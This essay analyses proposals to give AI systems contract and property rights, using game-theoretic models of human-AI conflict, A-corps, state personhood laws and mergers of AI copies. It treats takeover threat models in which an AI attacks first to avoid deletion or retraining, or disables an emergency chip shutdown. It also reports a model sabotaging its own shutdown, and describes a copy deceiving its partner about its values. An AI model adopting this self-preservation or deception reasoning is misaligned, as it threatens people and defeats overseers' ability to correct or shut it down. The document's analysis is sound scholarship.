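The danger comes from moderately powerful AIs, which humans can't reliably control but which would face a real risk in a fight. Suppose an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, and the owner could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The owner has a strong reason to switch, and the authorities would help if the AI resisted. Deletion or retraining would stop the AI from pursuing its current goals, so it has a reason to attack first.

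In the model, humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by permanently stopping humans from pursuing their goals. The payoffs, with the AI's first, are these:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The payoffs are those of the two copies' dilemma multiplied by a thousand, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. Threatening to punish the AI would not change this, because it already expects to be deleted. A contract not to attack would fail too, because a successful attack would leave either no court to hear the case or nobody to bring it.

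The numbers are only illustrations. If attacking a peaceful opponent yielded 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected peace from the other. Salib and Goldstein concentrate on the dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to escape, so their model shows how present law could lead to war but not how likely that is. But it reflects a real incentive problem, because an AI company keeps the gains from replacing an old AI system while everyone shares the risk that the system fights back.

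### One conflict or many small trades

Salib and Goldstein want to let the AI trade. Suppose it needs computing time for a project of its own and can design a vaccine that humans want. Without enforceable contracts, this exchange has the same payoffs as the original copies' dilemma, so neither side trades. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, each side gets 2 after a breach, compared with 3 if both keep the contract. The AI also needs property rights, because otherwise anybody could take its computing time after the trade. It needs the right to sue for deliberate harm as well, or people could bargain by threatening to destroy it.

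A successful attack is worth 5,000 but happens only once, while a trade worth 3 to each side can be repeated. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, so two sides that expect to trade for longer than that gain more from peace than from a successful attack.

This calculation ignores discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true if the AI is patient, but if it is too impatient, no number of trades is enough. With a discount factor of δ from one trade to the next, all the trades together are worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. This means the AI has to value a unit next year at 80% or more of a unit today if it trades once a day, and at over 99% if it trades once a month.

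Past trades don't give the AI a reason to hold back either. In the model, a player that attacks ends up with 5,000 however much it had earned before, but a real AI would presumably keep its earnings, so it would always compare the gain from attacking with the value of the trades still to come. If it expected only 1,000 more trades, worth 3,000 in total, it would attack.

Even when trade is worth more, each side will attack if it strongly expects the other to. If future trade is worth 6,000, the AI prefers to trade as long as it puts the chance of a human attack below 50%, but if future trade is worth 5,001, that limit drops to about 0.1%. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while AIs are still easy to control. Humans could take all the value of such an AI's work, so agreeing to share it would mean giving up value they could keep, which would be a believable sign that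 they want peace.

Supporters of the proposal also cite studies of people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trade have less religious conflict today, and Israelis were more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade. These findings support the general idea that trade discourages violence, but they may not apply to AI systems that, unlike people, could copy themselves or become far more capable in a year.

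Matthew Barnett reached a similar conclusion without a formal model in his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). An AI with goals of its own and no legal way to pursue them can only obey or break out. If it can sell its labour and keep the proceeds, it has a lawful alternative and less reason to deceive anyone. But a developer that spends 100 million on training would lose that money if the AI left on its first day, so the AI would probably have to start in debt, like Hanson's surgeons, who repay their clan for their training.

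### Why a right not to be harmed falls short

People who worry that AIs might suffer often propose a different kind of right, such as a right not to be deleted or retrained without good reason. Salib and Goldstein argue that such a right would do little for human safety on its own, because the owner could still make the AI work all day on the owner's projects. In their revised game, humans who exploit an obedient AI get a payoff of 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. The AI obeys because fighting would bring it only 1,000, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

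This peace is fragile. It would break down if exploiting a peaceful AI yielded only 3,999 in total, because the AI needs more than 1,000 of that to obey and humans need to keep more than 3,000. If the law gave the AI 1,000 anyway, humans would do better to leave it alone, but then the AI would do better to attack.

The AI also has little reason to expect the right to last, because humans lose as much from it as the AI gains. They would be tempted to repeal it, especially if they expected the AI to grow stronger, as in Fearon's model of preventive war. If they repealed contract rights instead, they would lose the vaccines they could have bought from the AI. But contract rights have this advantage only if the AI can refuse or resist. If humans could force it to design vaccines without payment, they would gain by repealing its contract rights too.

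### Which copy did it?

To enforce a contract, a court has to know who made it. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a household that lets Claude fix its slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and uses a group of cheap agents based on a third. Three months later, the FBI reports that the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the connection.

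The law first needs a way to identify the responsible human, which Arbel and colleagues call the problem of thin identity. But an owner may take every reasonable precaution and still not know what its AI agents are doing, so Arbel and colleagues think the law must also be able to penalise the AI itself. This requires thick identity, which means identifying an agent with stable goals that a penalty would affect.

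Fining one copy deters another only if the second cares what the first loses, so it would not work between copies that care only about themselves. Tests give some evidence of whether models care about their copies. According to Arbel and colleagues, Palisade Research found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when told that the computer held their only copy. This is consistent with some concern for copies, but Perrault and Wilder's results suggest that changing a word in the prompt could change that concern.

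### A company owned by people and run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose a form of company that makes it unnecessary to count the copies. An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. AIs would run it, and its human owners would be traceable through a public register.

The owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key, which a bank could check against the register in a fraction of a second, much as a browser checks a website. The manager could issue limited passes to other AIs, allowing one copy to read network settings, for example, and another to spend up to $100. Anything an AI did with a valid key or pass would count as the company's own act. The company couldn't blame a rogue copy, because the law wouldn't recognise the copy as a separate party.

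This gives the manager a strong reason to be careful about whom it trusts. If it shares the master key with a copy that wants everything for itself, the copy can spend the company's money and the manager has no legal remedy. A manager with a self-regarding goal would therefore give its own copies only narrow passes, and might reward them with computing time for their own projects. A company whose manager chooses badly runs out of money and can't buy the computing power its AIs need to run. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents with consistent goals. Ordinary companies face similar pressure and still have managers who enrich themselves, so the survivors may be less consistent than Arbel and colleagues expect.

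The A-corp also falls short of what Salib and Goldstein's argument for peace requires. Its human owners can pay themselves all the profits and close it down, which leaves an AI with its own goals no better off. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners of successful A-corps might choose to pay their AIs by letting them use some of the assets, but this would be only a relational contract.

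### Money to pay for harm

An A-corp would hold assets in its own name, so an injured person could claim compensation from it without finding out which copy was at fault. The owners would normally have limited liability, but courts could make them pay more if they had left the company with too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it for fraud. Owners who ordered the harm or caused it through negligence would also be personally liable.

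Customers can refuse to deal with a company that couldn't pay for its mistakes, but a pedestrian hit by a driverless car never had that choice. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose eventually requiring AIs that deal with the public to act through registered A-corps.

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank objects that A-corps would cost almost nothing to create. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) reprints his abstract. If a delivery business operates through one A-corp with assets of 1,000, the victim of an accident that costs 500 can recover the full amount. If the owner splits the business into 100 A-corps with 10 each, the victim can recover only 10. Zucca argues that minimum capital rules for each company become ineffective when owners can do this.

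He adds that a defect in one model can cause harm at every company that uses it. If all 100 companies had the same accident, the damage would be 50,000, and they would have only 1,000 between them. The developer is in the best position to prevent this, but under current rules it pays for only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage splitting, and want courts to be quick to make owners pay. Neither measure deals with shared defects, and doing so would require the developer to pay more or carry insurance.

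### What American states have ruled out

Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations whose members govern them through software. Arbel and colleagues consider an A-corp a modest step from these organisations.

Other state laws go in the opposite direction. Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills that declare AI non-conscious, deny it legal personhood or make related rules, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed such bills. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that the Idaho and Utah laws stop any government body from recognising an AI as a legal person. The sponsor of a similar bill in Oklahoma said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. The Oklahoma House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according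 to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A Kentucky legislator has proposed a law that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

These laws would prevent an AI from owning property in its own name, but they may not prevent an A-corp, because the legal person in an A-corp is the company. Tennessee's law excludes AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), but companies are not natural persons either. An Ohio bill would do more to block both proposals by denying AI systems legal rights as managers or property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. *Legal Personhood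 of Potential People* criticises legislators in Idaho and Utah for defining personhood by genetics, because both states already treat corporations as persons.

### Would a powerful AI still need people?

Trade can keep the peace only while each side has something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that, because of comparative advantage, an AI may gain from hiring people even if it does every job better. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she saves money by paying an accountant $300.

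Whether an AI gains more by trading with people depends on which resources it is short of. Suppose an hour on its chips earns it $100, and it would need one hour to inspect its own servers. It gains by paying a person anything less than $100 for the inspection, even if the person takes a week. But if the energy that supports a person for that week would earn the AI $200, it gains more by taking the energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails in that case. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee people a wage they could live on.

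The destruction caused by war gives an AI another reason to bargain. If a war would destroy 20% of everything and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each would expect 40%. By avoiding war, they would save the other 20% and could divide it by agreement. An AI that was certain to win without destroying anything would have no reason to settle for less than everything.

To stop AIs from becoming that strong, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to their rights. AIs would not be allowed to improve themselves without supervision or buy weapons and political influence, and they might have to record how they used their computing power. They would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. These rules need an enforcer that is still stronger than the AIs. Humans could also build a system to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs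 more than people and would not depend on a court. An AI planning an attack would have good reason to disable this system first.

### Contracts that the next generation has to honour

Hanson suggests treating more capable machines as a younger generation, bound by contracts and property to an older one that is in the position of his retirees. Each generation of AIs will also be overtaken by the next. Suppose the newest AIs could seize 10 from humans and older AIs, but have savings of 20 that they will need their successors to respect. With δ at 0.6, those savings are worth 12 to them today, so they honour the old claims if seizing the 10 would lead their successors to seize their savings.

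The arrangement fails if one generation doesn't expect to be overtaken, or if AIs can rob humans without weakening the rules that protect other AIs. Salib and Goldstein's model can't address this, because it treats all AIs as a single player. Arbel and colleagues reply that many A-corps would profit from trade and order, so they would have a reason to stop any that attacked the legal system. But the A-corps could just as well defend a system that protected only AIs. Arbel and colleagues add that humans would keep the vote and could tax A-corps, but this helps only while the A-corps obey the legislature.

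### Taking the rights back

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that granting personhood to today's leading AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. One worry is that humans might be unable to reverse the decision. Salib and Goldstein accept that strong legal protection could create a point of no return, but they expect people to unite against AI rights if AIs did something frightening enough. That is plausible after a failed attack, but less so if AIs gain influence gradually, because by then many people might work for A-corps or have their pensions invested in them.

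Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law would allow a compulsory off-switch even for an AI with the rights of a natural person. The authorities could suspend the AI, store its weights and current state, and review the decision periodically. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. An AI that cares about its own future has less to fear from suspension than from deletion, since it may run again. But a legal power to suspend an AI is of little use if the AI can prevent people from exercising it.

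Rights that are easy to withdraw also do less to prevent conflict. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI that saw more than about a one-in-1,667 chance of losing its rights between one deal and the next would expect less than 5,000 from trade, even if it didn't discount the future, and would do better to attack. Publishing strict conditions for suspension could reduce the AI's fear of losing its rights, if it could avoid meeting those conditions and trusted humans not to change them.

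## One joint project under a merger, a contract, shares and repeated dealing

The dilemma of the two copies who want one computer has the same structure as the conflict between humans and AIs that Salib and Goldstein describe, and its payoffs make the arrangements easy to compare. Each copy gets 3 a day if both keep to their own hours and 1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 5.

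Suppose the copies can choose among four arrangements, each with terms slightly stronger than cooperation requires. Under the contract, a defector is always caught and fined 2.5, and either copy may leave before a day's work begins. With shares, each copy keeps 55% of what it earns and gives 45% to the other. In repeated dealing, the copies have a discount factor δ of 0.6 and stop cooperating for good after a breach. In the merger, a successor weights A's payoff at 0.55 and B's at 0.45. It picks one of the dilemma's four outcomes and doesn't move money between the copies.

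| | At the start | Temptation rises from 5 to 5.9 | Half of all cheating goes unnoticed | A could earn 3.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract** (fine of 2.5) | Holds if the chance of detection times the fine is at least 2 | Fails unless the fine is at least 2.9 | Fails unless the fine is at least 4 | A leaves unless B pays it at least 0.5 |
| **Shares** (each keeps 55%) | Hold if each keeps at most 60% | Fail unless each keeps at most 50.8% | Hold if income stays visible | A leaves unless it gets a better split |
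| **Repeated dealing** (δ of 0.6) | Holds if δ is at least 0.5 | Holds, since δ need only be 0.59 | Fails unless δ is at least 0.67 | Fails unless δ is at least 0.73 and B pays A |
| **Completed merger** (weight of 0.55 on A) | No one is left to defect | No one can defect, but A gets 5.9 and B gets 0 | No change | No change |

The terms chosen here partly determine which arrangements fail. A fine of 10, for example, would still deter a breach under both the larger temptation and the poorer detection.

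### A larger temptation

A temptation of 5.9 is less than the 6 that the copies earn together by cooperating, so cooperation still produces the highest total. But under the contract, a lone defector keeps 3.4 after paying the fine, which is more than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. Both copies would agree to a higher fine, because neither expects to pay it and both want to keep earning 3.

Failure does less harm under shares. A lone defector keeps 55% of 5.9, or about 3.25, so it gains by cheating. But its partner receives the other 2.65, and would get only 1 by defecting as well. The partner therefore does better to keep cooperating, though both copies might defect if each hopes the other will give in. Lowering the share each keeps to 50% restores full cooperation.

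Repeated dealing still works, but only narrowly, because cheating gains 2.9 today and loses 2 on every later day, a loss worth 3 today. If the gain from cheating grew further, the copies could divide the work into smaller jobs, since they couldn't simply agree to value the future more. Kenyan growers and their buyers seem to have done something similar by keeping orders small enough to be safe.

The merged successor has nobody to cheat, but the change in payoffs changes which outcome it prefers. When the temptation was 5, it valued the outcome in which A alone defects at 0.55 × 5 = 2.75, so it preferred joint cooperation, worth 3. At 5.9, A defecting alone is worth about 3.25 to it, so it chooses that instead. B agreed to the merger expecting 3 a day and now gets nothing, although nobody has broken any agreement.

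This result is extreme because the successor values each copy's last unit as much as its first. If each copy's utility were the square root of what it receives, the successor would value the lopsided outcome at 1.34 and joint cooperation at 1.73, so it would continue to cooperate. Equal weights would also protect B at any temptation below 6, but the copies would have had to choose them before the merger.

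B can't ask for new weights afterwards because it has nothing left to withhold. The successor has no reason to offer them either. It judges any change to its goal by its current goal, and a larger weight on B would lead it to choose an outcome it now values at 3 over one it values at 3.25. It also holds all the residual control rights, so it decides whatever the copies failed to foresee.

### Cheating that is harder to see

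If half of all breaches go unnoticed, a fine of 2.5 costs a cheat only 1.25 on average. The copies can raise the fine to 4 if the cheat can afford it. Repeated dealing has no fine to raise, so with δ at 0.6 the copies need better monitoring or smaller jobs.

Shares work without anyone catching a cheat, because the cheat's extra income is shared however it was earned, but that income has to be visible. If each copy keeps 55%, cooperation continues when A always hides a tenth of its earnings, but not when A can hide just the 2 it gains by cheating. A would then keep the hidden 2 plus 55% of the remaining 3, or 3.65 in total.

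A known end date also makes cooperation through repeated dealing unravel, whereas contracts and shares still work on the last day. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) point out that agents can keep the same proportion of their own rewards whether they play once or a fixed number of times, since the exchange has to make cooperation worthwhile in each round separately.

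### A better offer for one side

Suppose A finds another machine that it could use alone, worth 3.5 a day. Under the contract, B can still keep A in the project with a side payment of 1, which leaves A with 4 and B with 2. The fine still deters both from cheating.

Unequal shares can achieve much the same result. If A keeps 65% of its earnings and B keeps 45%, A gets 3.60 from cooperation and B gets 2.40. A would get only 3.25 by defecting alone, and B only 2.25. If the original shares covered everything A earned anywhere, A would have no reason to leave. Leaving would give it 55% of the 3.5 and 45% of B's 1, or about 2.4, less than the 3 it already has.

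Repeated dealing does worse, because it can't sustain cooperation here. Each copy can gain 2 by cheating, or 4 between them, while the 6 a day they earn by cooperating is now only 1.5 more than they could earn apart. With δ at 0.6, that future gain is worth 2.25 today. A side payment can shift the temptation from one copy to the other, but the total temptation stays at 4, which is more than the 2.25 they would lose.

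After a merger, the second machine would belong to the successor, and A couldn't use it to demand more. Both copies might have welcomed this beforehand. When neither knows which of them will find a machine, a contract with side payments would leave each with either 4 or 2, while a merger would give each 3 whoever finds it. Copies that dislike risk would prefer the merger, provided they sign before the discovery. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* makes the general point with home insurance, which has to be bought before lightning strikes the house. But agents who bind themselves early give up the chance to learn more first.

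People who share risks without a court to enforce the terms usually can't keep those terms fixed. Suppose two farmers harvest 10 and 2. Full pooling would give each of them 6, but the lucky farmer may not give up 4 unless the other's future help is worth it. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, show that the best arrangement keeps the balance between two such households constant until one would rather leave, then shifts it just far enough to make that household stay. Their model explained how spending responded to income in three Indian villages better than full pooling did, although it predicted that wealthier households would consume more than they did.

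Marriages show a similar pattern. In *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply*, Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues (2023) tested whether American couples kept fixed weights on each spouse's interests, bargained afresh each period, or renegotiated only when one spouse would otherwise prefer to leave. When one spouse's wage rose, that spouse tended to work less and the other more, and wage changes from earlier years still had this effect. These results fit occasional renegotiation, though many couples behaved as if their weights were fixed. A successor agent built to keep fixed weights wouldn't need the legal enforcement that spouses mostly lack.

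### Two mergers that rational agents would refuse

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* shows that a merger can fail before it begins. Dai imagines one AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if its product fills at least 60% of the universe they can reach, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, but both will fail if they fight a ruinous war or split the universe evenly.

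Suppose their successor gives the two goals equal weight and would have a 90% chance of success with paperclips and an 89% chance with staples. It would make only paperclips. The staple maker can work this out in advance, so it refuses to merge. It would accept a merger in which a coin toss decided what to make, since that gives it a chance of about 45%. But the successor wouldn't toss the coin, because it values paperclips at 0.45, staples at 0.445 and the toss at the average of the two. In standard decision theory, a gamble between two options can never be better than both.

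Dai concludes that two rational AIs may be willing to merge only into an AI that is irrational by the usual definition. They could instead toss the coin while building the successor. Both AIs would hand their assets to a program they have inspected, which would then toss the coin and adopt the winner's goal. The handover has to come first, because an AI that lost the toss while it still held its assets would have every reason to back out. A contract to toss a coin has the same weakness, since only an extremely powerful court could make the loser give up most of the universe. Dai's example is therefore a stronger objection to fixed weights than to merging.

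In Dai's other example, two AIs with different beliefs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Tomorrow they can try combinations at $1 per try. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90% sure that it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ. If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its guess, which is more than the 2 it could get otherwise, so both try. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance. It would expect only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from trying either guess, so it would try neither. Both AIs would refuse the merger because each expects to lose by it.

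At least one of the AIs must be badly wrong, because two different combinations can't both be 90% likely. An outsider who trusted them equally would also keep the money. But each AI has to decide using its own beliefs, and by those beliefs the cautious successor is making a mistake.

### A successor that settles bets

Fixed weights are also a poor choice when the parties will learn later who was right. In an example from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), Alice is 90% sure a cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. A robot that always halves the cake gives each of them 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27.

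To carry out this plan, the robot has to change its weights after it sees the cake. Suppose it starts with equal weights and multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what happened. If the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. The robot now values giving Alice the whole cake at 27 and halving it at 20. Alice and Bob both accepted the rule before they saw the cake, so this isn't renegotiation.

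The same approach would solve the problem of the safe. A successor could judge each AI's prospects by that AI's own beliefs. It would value each guess at 2.7 on behalf of the AI that made it, so it would pay for both attempts.

The danger is that the bets never stop, whereas under separate contracts Bob could lose two and decline the third. If he is equally wrong about three cakes in a row, his weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.001. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch warned that people might agree to such a system because it looked excellent according to their own beliefs, and then do very badly under it. He didn't recommend the rule, and said he had no formula for balancing fairness against the benefits of bringing everyone together.

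### Inspecting the successor

The single inspection that made merging attractive to Dai works only if the inspectors understand what they are inspecting. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* argues that this would require much better interpretability, the ability to work out what happens inside a model. Building the successor together helps less if its makers have to train it, because they can watch every step of training and still not know what goal it has produced.

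How accurate the inspection has to be depends on what A could do instead of merging. Suppose A has a δ of 0.99 and sees a 10% chance that the successor secretly works only for B. A faithful successor gives A 3 a day, worth 300 in total, and a rigged one gives it nothing, so the merger is worth 270. A could instead make an agreement that it can leave, with the same 10% chance that B is dishonest. If B cheats on the first day, A gets 0 that day and then 1 a day on its own, worth 99 in total. The agreement is therefore worth 279.9 before accounting for policing. Merging is better for A only if policing the agreement would reduce A's payoff by more than about 0.11 a day.

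Inspecting the successor also can't show whether its makers described their own goals honestly. Suppose the copies agree on equal weights, but A convinces B that A values everything twice as much as it really does. The successor would then value joint cooperation at 4.5 and A alone defecting at 5, so it would choose the second, which gives A 5 and B nothing. A could use the same lie to get a better price in a contract, but B could limit the damage more easily by refusing the price or leaving when the contract ended.

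### Control, exit and second thoughts

Agents that keep their own assets don't have to stake everything on one plan. If two agents merge and their shared plan has a 5% chance of destroying all their assets, there is a 5% chance that both lose everything. If they stay separate and each has an independent 5% chance of losing everything, the chance that both do is 0.25%. Two copies of one program would gain less from staying separate, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

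Merged companies are free to separate, and often do. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *M&A Breakups* (2020), 46% of 1,365 mergers and acquisitions by S&P 500 firms between 1983 and 2010 ended in a break-up. In *The Success of Acquisitions* (1992), Kaplan and Weisbach found that buyers in a sample of large deals from 1971 to 1982 had sold almost 44% of the acquired companies by the end of 1989.

Not all of these break-ups were failures. Kaplan and Weisbach judged 34% to 50% of the sales they could classify to be unsuccessful, while the later study's estimates of failure are as high as 77%. A buyer may sell a company because it has finished improving it or because another owner can use it better. Companies would presumably choose more carefully if they could never sell what they had bought, so irreversible mergers might go wrong less often. Even so, experienced managers with expensive advisers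 often come to want a merger undone, which is a reason to value the ability to undo it.

The option to leave can also protect those who stay. In the 1970s and 1980s, many American states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Stevenson and Wolfers, in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, estimate that these laws reduced domestic violence by about 30% and suicide among women by 8–16%. Divorces rose only slightly and temporarily, so they conclude that violence also fell in marriages that continued, because an abused spouse could now credibly threaten to leave. Their violence figures come from only two surveys, in 1976 and 1985, but their suicide figures cover every year from 1964 to 1996. A copy that has merged can't make such a threat, so it depends entirely on the goal the successor already has.

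Easy exit also makes shared investment harder. Theloudis and colleagues note that couples need a lot of commitment to invest in things they own together. The Dutch East India Company's investors needed similar commitment to pay for forts. Transferable shares are a useful compromise because an owner can leave without the fort being broken up.

Separate agents can also correct mistakes that neither noticed at the start. Suppose the copies forget to require the computer to keep backups, and A loses 0.5 a day as a result. If they amend their contract after ten days, A loses 5. If a successor has the same gap in its goal and never fixes it, A's discounted loss is 50 when δ is 0.99. B may demand payment for agreeing to the amendment, but A's ability to leave limits how much B can ask.

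The copies could try to get the benefits of both by building a successor that returns their assets after a year. The successor would have to want to return them, since otherwise keeping them would serve its goal better. The copies would have to check for this desire when they inspected the successor, and agree in advance who gets the computer back.
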